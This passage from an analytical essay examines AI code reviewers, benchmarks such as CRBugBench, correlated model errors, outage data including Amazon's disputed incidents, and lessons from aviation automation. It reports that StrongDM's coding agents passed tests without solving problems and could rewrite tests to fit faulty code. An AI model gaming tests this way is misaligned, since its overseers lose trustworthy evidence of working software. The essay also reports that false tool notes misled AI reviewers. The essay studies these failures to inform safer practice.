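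Others want people to apply their judgment earlier. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain proposes that people review a specification, which states what the software must do, and that machines check the code against it. Jain's company, Aviator, sells tools to engineering teams, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that. Someone may prevent more harm by spending an hour deciding what a payment retry must never do than by spending it reading the retry code.

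A team at the security company StrongDM forbids people to write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the team's AI agents soon began passing tests without solving the problem, since a function that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test. An agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does and what should happen, and often stored them outside the codebase. It also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs to run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. McCarthy does not say how many faults reached customers, so it is hard to judge how well this works.

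Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) warns that regulation isn't ready for software that no person has reviewed. Monperrus rightly replies that automatic checks already block faulty releases without a named person behind each decision, but those checks usually work alongside a person who approves the change.

### How many real bugs do AI reviewers find?

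In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released CRBugBench, which tests AI reviewers on bugs from real projects. Of its 1,800 tasks, 1,000 come from 98 public projects and 800 from two private code collections at one large company. Each task contains a pull request and a bug that it is known to have introduced.

Half of the public tasks use bugs that a reviewer pointed out before the change was merged. To find them, the researchers collected 1.4 million review discussions, removed comments that were automated, very short or rejected, and took a sample from each project. A language model then discarded comments about things like style and naming, which left 865 bugs.

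The other half use bugs that people discovered after merging. To find the source of each bug, the researchers traced the lines changed by its fix to the pull request that had last touched them. That pull request might not have caused the bug, for example if it only tidied the code, so the researchers had a language model check. That left 689 bugs, and the researchers used 500 of each kind. They also examined 40 of the bugs themselves and judged that 37 were real and possible to detect.

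The AI reviewer receives the change, its title and description, and the project as it stood at the time. The researchers restrict its internet access and don't tell it that there is a bug. It lists the problems it finds, the most serious first, and three other AI models vote on whether any listed problem matches the known bug. For the public tasks, the table shows how often the bug was among the first five problems listed.

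| When people found the bug | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| After merging | 36.4% | 64.2% |
| Average | 47.7% | 71.9% |

These bugs had got past whatever human review the changes received. An AI reviewer would have flagged 64.2% of them, at an average cost of about three dollars per review. That percentage is the most important figure for the argument, because Premise 6 is false for those bugs. The rate also rose by more than 27 percentage points in five months, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But the benchmark can include only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so it is weak evidence about faults that go undetected for years.

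Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on the private code. Only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, but this explains only about a fifth of the drop. Models may also lack knowledge of the company's business, or they may have memorized some of the public projects in training. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found clear signs of such memorization in a different test. Claude Opus 5.5 was given only reports of problems in the public project Django, yet it reproduced about two thirds of the lines that were in the official fixes but not in the reports. Scores on famous public projects may therefore overstate how well an AI reviewer would do on the invented online shop's private payment code.

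Yang and colleagues analyzed the failures of six large models used as code reviewers. The models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. The ten models tested spent most of their effort reading and searching, and only about 8% running code. Some also relied on the author's description of what the code did. In one task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was meant to do.

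The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six problems per change, but the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug, so the others could be useful or waste a reviewer's time. The benchmark also doesn't score design quality.

The benchmark also doesn't compare AI reviewers directly with people. Half of its bugs are ones that people caught and half are ones they missed, so the 50% catch rate that Yang and colleagues report for people only reflects how the bugs were chosen. If the researchers had chosen 800 bugs that people caught and 200 that they missed, people would have scored 80%. The paper's estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% depends on the same equal split, because it adds the agent's 64.2% of the missed half to the 50% that people caught.

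### What is an AI reviewer's approval worth?

A team that wants to stop reading code needs to know how often an AI reviewer approves a bad change. Shen and colleagues asked three Claude models to review 90 agent-written changes to Django that had all passed a popular benchmark's tests. The researchers ran stronger tests, checked each result, and classed 55 of the changes as wrong and 35 as correct.

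Opus 5.5 did best, at its highest effort setting in the experiment. It rejected only two of the 35 correct changes but accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones, so its objections were much stronger evidence than its approvals. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, using it to filter them would raise the share that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%. That is a useful improvement, but roughly one in eleven accepted changes would still be wrong.

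The true figure could be better, because some of the "wrong" changes may have been acceptable. An AI model later examined the 55 changes and judged that, for 32 of them, the problem report didn't ask for the behavior that the stronger test required. In those cases, the reviewer's understanding of what the software was supposed to do may have differed from what the test checked.

False alarms can be much more common in other settings. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed descriptions of computer hardware. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. When a reviewer rejects half of all good work, people have to do more checking to find out which objections are real.

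### When a second AI makes the same mistake

Two checks are much stronger than one only if they miss different things. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of faults get past both (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If they miss the same faults, 30% get past both and the second review catches nothing new.

An AI author and an AI reviewer can share the same misunderstanding. If training taught a model the wrong rule for how banks treat unanswered payments, it may write a faulty retry, and a reviewer built on that model may miss the error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026), the source of the aircraft maintenance example, tested this idea with planted bugs. One bug, which Claude missed every time, made a function calculate interest rates in a way bond traders would consider wrong.

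Zietsman then gave five more faulty functions to AI tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. One function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and all four tools missed the error in every run. Another swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Google's tool caught that error in all five runs, but all five reviews from Anthropic's Claude described the swapped values as the official rule.

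These results show that models can have the same gaps in knowledge, and that using a different model to review the code sometimes helps. But the experiments covered only 15 functions in total, and Zietsman planted the bugs, so they can't show how often an AI author naturally makes mistakes that its reviewer will miss.

Larger tests suggest that a reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its independence. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer of this material. A cheaper model from another company was no better than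 Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read and rewrite a draft but couldn't run it.

| Author | Without review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

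GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so models can sometimes correct their own mistakes. Claude fixed three of its own programs and broke three others. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it fixed three programs and broke 13, which shows that a different model can make programs worse if it is a weaker judge. The tasks were self-contained puzzles with precise instructions, so we can learn little from them about mistakes that arise from a vague request.

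*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs written by different AI models fail on the same inputs, using 12 mostly older models and 224 problems. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests and their failures are unrelated, they should have about 1.2 failed tests in common (6 × 6 ÷ 30). The actual overlap was far larger than unrelated failures would produce, especially on unusual inputs. Letting five programs vote on each answer raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if failures were unrelated. When all five programs came from the same model, voting gave only about a quarter of the possible gain.

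Human reviewers share blind spots too, particularly if they have the same training and have read the same incomplete request. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program, and their versions failed together much more often than expected by chance. Later researchers identified gaps and ambiguities in specifications as an important cause of these failures.

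False output from another tool can also mislead an AI reviewer. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked AI models to look for security holes in 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Some models also received false notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. When the notes listed a missing safety check as present, detection of real holes fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that listed an existing check as missing did little harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Liu and Gao compare this to automation bias in people. Having a model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and could have been chance.

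A company that adds a second AI reviewer should therefore choose a capable one, preferably from a different model family, and shouldn't tell it that the first reviewer found no problems. But another reviewer won't help much if the code breaks a rule that no model has access to, so someone has to supply that rule.

### Do people review better with AI help?

Most companies that use AI reviewers still have a person make the final decision. A 2024 controlled experiment gave expert developers AI-written reviews to work from. Yang and colleagues and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) both report that the experts found more minor problems but no more serious ones. The AI reviews redirected the experts' attention but didn't save them time or make them more confident.

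The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so that result is mostly of historical interest. But the shift in attention may persist with newer models. If an AI reviewer flags four places in a code change, the engineer will probably look hard at those four, which helps if the serious fault is in one of them and hurts if it is somewhere else.

Evidence from everyday work at the time was mixed. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied the software division of Beko, a home appliance maker, after it introduced an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, which meant they had made the suggested change. Most of those surveyed saw a minor improvement in quality. But the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, and the trend varied between projects. The study didn't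 establish whether fewer serious faults reached users.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared reviews by people and ChatGPT on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested, but it raised many other issues, about 40% of which were meaningful. People and AI therefore seem to notice different things, which is a good reason to use both, although someone has to sort out the 60% of those issues that aren't meaningful. The study left experiments on people and AI reviewing together for future work.

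AI reviewers have already done tens of millions of reviews, but no published experiment appears to have repeated the 2024 comparison with a current model. It is therefore unknown whether an experienced engineer in late 2026 catches more serious faults with an AI reviewer than without one.

The answer could depend on the kind of fault, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of faults that are visible in the code but only 20% of those that depend on knowing the business. An alert engineer catches 50% of the first kind and 60% of the second, but might relax when the AI reviewer is present and catch only 10% of each. The last two columns assume that the engineer's misses are unrelated to the AI reviewer's.

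| Kind of fault | AI reviewer alone | Alert engineer alone | AI reviewer and alert engineer | AI reviewer and relaxed engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code | 80% | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| Depends on knowing the business | 20% | 60% | 68% | 28% |

The AI reviewer more than makes up for the engineer's inattention to visible faults, but for faults that aren't visible, the company ends up much worse off than if it had kept an alert engineer and no AI reviewer. A benchmark made up mostly of visible faults wouldn't show this loss, and a manager who saw the total number of bugs falling would miss it too.

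The double charge falls partly into each row. Programmers know the danger of a lost reply well, so a good AI reviewer would probably flag that the shop's retry could charge a customer twice and recommend a unique payment number. It is less likely to account for this bank discarding payment numbers after five minutes if that fact is only in somebody's memory.

### What tests and proofs guarantee

A passing test guarantees only that the program gave the expected result under the conditions tested. Shen and colleagues calculated that stronger tests rejected 18.6% (2,682 of 14,446) of agent-written changes that had passed a benchmark's original tests. Some of the stronger tests were too strict, but many of the rejected changes probably contained mistakes that the original tests missed.

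A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification, detailed enough for another program to check each step. It covers every case the specification describes. An agent can write the proof, and nobody needs to trust the agent, because the checker will reject an invalid step. Proof checking therefore addresses the problem of shared blind spots, which a second AI reviewer can't do.

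The online shop could specify that no order ever leads to more than one charge. If the bank charges at most once for each payment number, a program that creates one number for an order, saves it and reuses it for every attempt will charge the customer at most once. A proof could establish that the program always reuses the same number, whatever the combination of lost messages, slow replies and crashes. There are far more of these combinations than anyone could test.

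But the proof depends on the assumption about the bank. If the bank deletes payment numbers after five minutes and the program retries the payment after six, the customer can pay twice even though every step of the proof is correct. A proof about the shop's code can't show how the bank behaves, so someone has to ask the bank how long it keeps payment numbers, or know from experience that this needs checking.

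The specification can also be wrong. "If the bank does not answer within ten seconds, send the payment again" is what the manager wanted, and a proof could show that the faulty program does exactly that. "No order leads to more than one charge" is better, but a program that never charges anyone would satisfy it, much like the StrongDM function that always returned "true". The shop also needs to require that orders ship only after a successful payment. Each requirement sounds obvious once it is written down, but leaving one out produces no error.

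In Zietsman's experiments, scenarios run as automated tests caught every planted bug, including the medical-rule bug that all four AI tools missed. A test that contains the rule works even if no model has learned it. But Zietsman wrote each scenario to catch a bug he already knew about, whereas a team writing scenarios for new software doesn't know where the bugs will be.

In *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong*, Aviator describes trying the approach on a complete feature. Its team spent two days writing and reviewing a specification, and an agent then wrote about 6,000 lines of code. A second agent checked the code against 65 requirements in six minutes and marked 60 as passed, four as failed and one as partly passed. The team says reviewing the specification exposed problems that would otherwise have required rework. This was one feature at a company that sells such tools,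 and the company doesn't say in the article whether anyone confirmed the 60 passes.

One reader of Jain's article objected that writing a complete specification in ordinary language can be harder than writing the code. That is surely true for some software, since a specification that settles every detail is close to being a program. But engineers don't need to specify everything to the same degree. They can write strict requirements for payments and let the agent choose the color of a button, as long as they can tell which decisions are dangerous.

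Better machine checks therefore reduce how much code senior engineers need to read, but engineering judgment is still necessary. The person who writes "no order leads to more than one charge" has to imagine the lost reply, just as a good reviewer does. AI can suggest what might go wrong, and checking a page of requirements takes far less time than checking thousands of lines of code, which would ease the shortage of reviewers. Nobody seems to have measured whether experienced engineers are better at noticing a missing requirement than a missing line of code, or whether they stay good at it once they no longer write or repair code.

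## Has software become less reliable as AI writes more of it?

Agents let companies make more changes, so more defects can reach production even if every check works as well as before. A rise in failures is therefore weak evidence that engineers' judgment has declined.

### How many defects escape?

The estimated number of escaped defects is the number of changes, times the average number of defects per change, times the share of defects that tests miss, times the share of the remainder that reviewers miss. In an example with invented numbers, a company makes 100 changes a month with an average of half a defect each, or 50 defects in all. Tests catch 60% of them, which leaves 20. Reviewers catch half of those, and the other 10 escape.

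Agents then triple the number of changes. They make mistakes as often as people did and the checks work as well as before, so 30 defects escape instead of 10. If the reviewers also start catching only 35% of the defects that reach them, 39 escape. In this example, the extra changes add more than twice as many escaped defects (20) as the decline in review (9).

The company responds by adding an AI reviewer, which catches 60% of the defects that the tests missed. That leaves 24 for people to find. If they still catch 35%, about 16 escape.

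| Invented example | Changes | Defects that get past tests | Defects that reach a human reviewer | Defects that escape | Escaped defects per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Three times as many changes | 300 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Human reviewers also catch less | 300 | 60 | 60 | 39 | 13 |
| An AI reviewer checks first | 300 | 60 | 24 | About 16 | About 5 |

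The last row is optimistic because it assumes that people catch the same share of the defects the AI reviewer misses as they do of all defects. The AI reviewer will probably catch the ones that are easiest for anyone to see, leaving those that people also tend to miss. Without the AI reviewer, people would have caught 21 of the 60 defects. If it catches 16 of those 21, people add only five, and 19 defects escape. If it catches all 21, people add nothing, and 24 escape. The AI reviewer may also catch fewer than 60% of defects if it shares a misunderstanding with the agent that wrote the code.

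With the AI reviewer, the company releases about half as many defects per change as it did before it used agents, yet its customers encounter about 60% more defects each month. A manager who counts defects per change and a customer who counts defects per month could reasonably disagree about whether the software has become more reliable.

### What surveys and company data show

The best-known evidence on outcomes comes from DORA, a Google research program that has studied software teams for more than a decade. According to its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, DORA's 2024 survey linked each 25% increase in AI adoption to about 7.2% more instability in software delivery and 1.5% less throughput. Instability is roughly how often a release goes wrong and needs repair. In the 2025 survey, heavier AI users reported higher throughput than otherwise similar people, but also more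 instability.

The survey can't show that AI caused the instability. Its measure of AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it, and how much they trust its output. People who trust AI more may check its output less, so the results could partly reflect lax checking. 61% of respondents never used AI as an agent, so the survey mostly covers work with chatbots and tools that complete lines of code.

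Most respondents (59%) also thought AI had improved the quality of their code, and only 10% saw any harm. Releases can become less stable even as code improves if the checks fall behind. According to Google Cloud (2025), a greater volume of changes leads to instability when teams lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that under constant pressure to move faster, "stability kind of comes second."

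Google found that unstable software delivery was associated with worse product performance and more burnout, however much AI people used. It also tested whether instability matters less if AI helps teams repair their mistakes quickly, and found no evidence that it does.

Some companies have adjusted their checks to the larger volume of code changes. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company responded by reviewing its testing, monitoring, and ability to undo bad releases.

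In May 2026, DORA published another report, on the financial return on AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) sums it up as a warning that AI without good engineering "just scales your problems." *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the same report, describes a model in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. At those rates, a company that also went from 100 changes to 300 would go from five failures to 18.

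The blog post also reports a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, where an incident is a failure serious enough that engineers have to respond. Faros AI, a company that sells measurements of engineering work, reports a rise of 242.7% in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, so the two figures probably aren't independent. The Faros AI figure comes from its 2026 data on 22,000 developers, from which the company concludes that the chance of an incident after a merged change has more than tripled.

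This figure is hard to reconcile with the blog post's other figure, a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. If both described the same companies, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet the post says that teams were completing more work. The two figures may come from different groups of companies, or the post may have averaged each company's percentage change, which would give great weight to a few companies that started with hardly any incidents. Either way, it would be unwise to conclude that a typical change has become three times as likely to cause an incident.

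Faros AI also found that bugs per developer rose 54%, while the size of pull requests rose 51.3%. If developers merged as many pull requests as before, they produced about 50% more code, which would account for nearly all the extra bugs. If they merged more, as other surveys suggest, bugs per line may have fallen.

Other vendors report problems too. According to DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), AI wrote more than half of merged code in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 30% in the company's first-quarter figures. DX also mentions growing concern about failure rates and developers' confidence in changes. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey that attributes more debugging and more failures to AI-generated code. The software company Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells debugging tools and has an obvious interest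 in that conclusion.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages caused by AI code. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that reliability has declined. Nearly every organization has also had outages caused by human-written code. As AI writes more code, it will cause a larger share of failures even if the total stays the same.

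The newest vendor data are more encouraging. CircleCI, which sells a service that runs automated tests, analyzed more than 22 million test workflows from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that the success rate on main branches, the official copies of programs, had recovered from a five-year low, and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. This suggests that teams can adapt within months. But a test run succeeds when the tests find nothing wrong, so the invented online shop's double charge, which passes its test, would count as a success.

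Together, these sources make it fairly likely that heavy AI use led to less stable releases, at least through 2025. They don't give a trustworthy estimate of the size of the effect, and most of the recent numbers come from companies that sell products meant to fix the problem.

### Speed and complexity after adopting Cursor

Following projects before and after they adopt an AI tool is a stronger design than a survey. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, did this for 806 public GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified adopters by the Cursor settings files left in their projects.

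Projects change for many reasons, so the researchers also chose 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor, matching them on programming language and recent activity. They compared how much each group changed over the same months. If the adopters' code became 50% more complex while the other projects' code became 10% more complex, for example, the researchers would attribute the difference to Cursor.

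In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added roughly three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from a tool that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%, a score for how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. They were larger in projects where Cursor's users had done most of the work, which strengthens the case that Cursor caused them.

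Most of the increase in warnings and complexity came from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for each project's growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. In terms of the escaped-defect model, Cursor clearly raised the volume of code, but the study provides little evidence that it raised the number of problems per line. The remaining 9% still matters because reviewers are more likely to miss something in code that is harder to understand.

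Complexity also slowed later work. Doubling a project's complexity reduced the lines added the following month by about 39%. The paper's figure is 64.5%, but this appears to be an arithmetic error, because its estimate of −0.718 on a logarithmic scale works out to about 39%. Complexity rose by less than 50%, but it would have had to more than quadruple to cancel Cursor's initial boost. The researchers think many developers were excited at first, then grew frustrated and stopped using the tool.

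These results are weak evidence of whether software fails more often, because the researchers measured warnings and code complexity, not outages. The projects also had a median of three contributors, so many may not have had a separate expert reviewer. A team may adopt Cursor just as it begins a burst of new work, which would add code with any tool. The data end in August 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

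### Do agents make more mistakes than people?

The argument about declining reliability depends heavily on the average number of defects in each change, which is the quantity researchers know least about. Improta and colleagues compared human and AI functions and found different weaknesses in each, but their comparison may not establish that average.

But the comparison used the AI models' first attempts, written without the surrounding program. The human versions came from public projects, and many had probably already been tested, reviewed and fixed. A coding agent can read the whole program, run the tests and correct its own mistakes before anyone sees the result, so its changes may contain far fewer faults than those first attempts.

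The AI functions had about half as many branches, the points where a program chooses between alternatives. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rise in complexity among Cursor's users, because the two studies measured different things. An AI model can write short, simple functions and still make a project more complex if it writes many of them or connects them in ways that are hard to follow. A function may also be short because it lacks necessary code. The shop's faulty retry is simpler than a correct one because it doesn't handle a lost reply.

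Improta and colleagues also point out that review habits and automatic tools developed around human mistakes. A reviewer may know that tired colleagues forget to update a second file, but not expect an agent to call a library that doesn't exist. Reviewers would then miss a larger share of defects without having lost any skill, because the mistakes are new to them. They could learn to recognize these mistakes with practice.

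The ideal evidence would compare the rates of escaped defects in changes made by agents and by people, for work of similar difficulty in the same company. Teams tend to give agents different tasks from the ones people keep, so even a company with perfect records would have to choose carefully which changes to compare.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported what looked like a clear case of AI making software less reliable. Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, on March 5, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon said at the time that "a software code deployment" had caused the outage. The following Tuesday, the managers and engineers who run the site's technology met to discuss the problems.

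The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for the meeting. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one did widespread damage, and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes." The causes it listed included new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established." The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

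Amazon denied much of this. It told Fortune that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it did not require senior engineers to approve such changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In its own post, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, but that the real cause was that its systems had let one team's error spread too far. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

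The Financial Times reported that it had seen two versions of the briefing note and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg (2026) adds in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that CNBC obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

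The two accounts are partly compatible. The deleted reference concerned a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's denial covers outages over about a week in 2026. The two sides also used different terms. If an engineer asks an AI tool which setting to change and then changes it by hand, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. This distinction matters for review, though Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, treats it with sarcasm. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines may never learn that they were based on bad advice.

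Accounts of the approval rule conflict. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or adopted in a weaker form, but there is no public evidence to settle the question.

Amazon's claim that the one AI-related incident had a cause "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, since by the company's own account the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. Amazon could argue more convincingly that the engineer might have read the outdated wiki and made the same mistake without AI. But someone who opens an old page may notice its date or ask a colleague whether it is still right, and an AI tool's summary can remove the signs that would prompt them to check.

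Amazon had already disputed reports about two smaller outages at its cloud business, AWS. According to Futurism, employees told the Financial Times that engineers had let AI tools act without intervention and had not needed anyone else to approve the changes, as they normally would. Amazon said it was a coincidence that AI was involved and that the same thing could happen with any tool. According to The Stack, the company said one of the events had not affected AWS at all, but it also introduced mandatory peer review for access to running systems.

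Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, according to a report by the technology news site The Register, carried in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Amazon gave The Register no data for checking this claim. An outsider would need the number of changes made with and without AI, how many in each group caused incidents, and some measure of how risky the changes in each group were.

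### Outages in November 2026

Several large failures in November revived the question. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* reports that Microsoft's online office services went down worldwide for about a day from November 12, and that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures for more than four hours on the 13th. Nobody had linked either failure to AI when Roda wrote on November 25. Hanna and Muldowney's *Why is Everything Breaking?* reports that newly installed fiber-optic cable was eventually blamed for the halted flights.

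Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. According to the company's initial account, as described in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), Microsoft released a fix in July for the computers that handle incoming traffic for its office services. The fix contained a fault that made the computers lock up under a particular kind of load, which did not occur for more than three months. Woodruff sees this as a warning about AI-written code because ordinary human review missed the fault. The outage is at least a reminder that expert review let serious faults through before agents took over the writing.

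AI may have contributed to other outages indirectly. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that technology staff were rushing to repair security flaws that AI had uncovered, and that some of the repairs caused failures. In the escaped-defect model, AI increases the number of changes in this case without writing any of them. An attacker with a similar AI tool might find the same flaw, so the repairs are urgent and engineers have good reason to spend less time checking them. A company could have more outages and still be safer overall if the repairs prevented worse attacks.

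### Is weaker senior judgment to blame?

No public evidence links any of these failures to a senior engineer whose judgment had declined. The rise in failures could come from more changes, haste, staff cuts, or a combination of these. Investigators could begin to tell the explanations apart if they had good records.

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| More changes | Failures rise in step with the number of changes, while failures per change stay about the same |
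| Haste | Failures cluster among changes that people approved very quickly or did not review |
| Staff cuts | Failures cluster in systems whose experts have left, including in code that people wrote |
| Weaker senior judgment | Experienced reviewers miss faults they used to catch, even with enough time and in systems they know |

An increase in the amount of code could explain much of the evidence. It accounts for most of the extra warnings in the projects that adopted Cursor, and it could account for most of the extra bugs that Faros AI counted.

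There are also signs of haste and missing review. If the employees' account of the two AWS incidents is right, no second person had to approve either change, so there was no reviewer whose judgment could have failed. Faros AI found that 31% more pull requests were merging without review. One developer told Google's researchers that managers now expected more features in less time and set harder deadlines. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant, told Rogelberg that he objected to "speed for its own sake," not to using AI.

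Staff cuts are a plausible cause of the incidents at Amazon, though they may have made the problem worse rather than started it. The company laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, and PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that a rule requiring senior approval would add to the work of those who remained. But if the pattern of incidents began in the third quarter of 2025, it started before the October layoffs. Many of the people laid off that month were middle managers, who may have done little code review.

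That early start is also some evidence against skill decay, since few engineers had relied heavily on agents for long by the summer of 2025. It is weaker evidence against lapses of attention, which can develop within days. And if Treadwell did want senior engineers to approve more changes, he presumably still trusted their judgment and thought too few changes were reaching them.

The case of the engineer who followed the bad advice comes closest to a failure of judgment. But Amazon has not said how experienced this person was, how much they relied on AI, or whether they would have questioned the same advice a year earlier. Following confidently worded but wrong advice could be automation bias, which people can show on their first day with a new tool.

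Current failure data would also be slow to show a real decline in judgment. Microsoft's faulty repair ran for more than three months before it caused an outage, so the failures of late 2026 partly reflect reviews from the summer or earlier. If reviewers lose skill gradually while AI reviewers and tests improve, the total number of failures could fall for a time. The harm would then come mainly from faults that only someone with long experience of the system would catch, and those may be too rare to show up in a monthly average.

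## What has aviation found about people who supervise automation?

It is hard to tell from records of software failures whether an engineer has lost skill or stopped looking closely. Aviation researchers can test for each more directly by putting a pilot in a simulator and making the automation fail. They have found that people who supervise automation, even experts, tend to check it too little, and that airline pilots are much worse at some tasks than others once the automation is off.

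### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described both problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Usually this means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

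An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge pointed out that this skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than normal.

The operator also has to work out what is wrong. People find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would not have that experience. Even a knowledgeable operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes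 early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people, since even an attentive person has no good basis for rejecting one.

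She concluded that operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in and so get the least practice. Her suggestions included a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator sessions where that was impractical. She advised against making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

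Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and her knowledge of industry, and did not test these predictions herself. Later experiments support her predictions about monitoring and diagnosis better than those about manual control.

### Complacency in the laboratory

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they described as the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They had to steer manually and manage the fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

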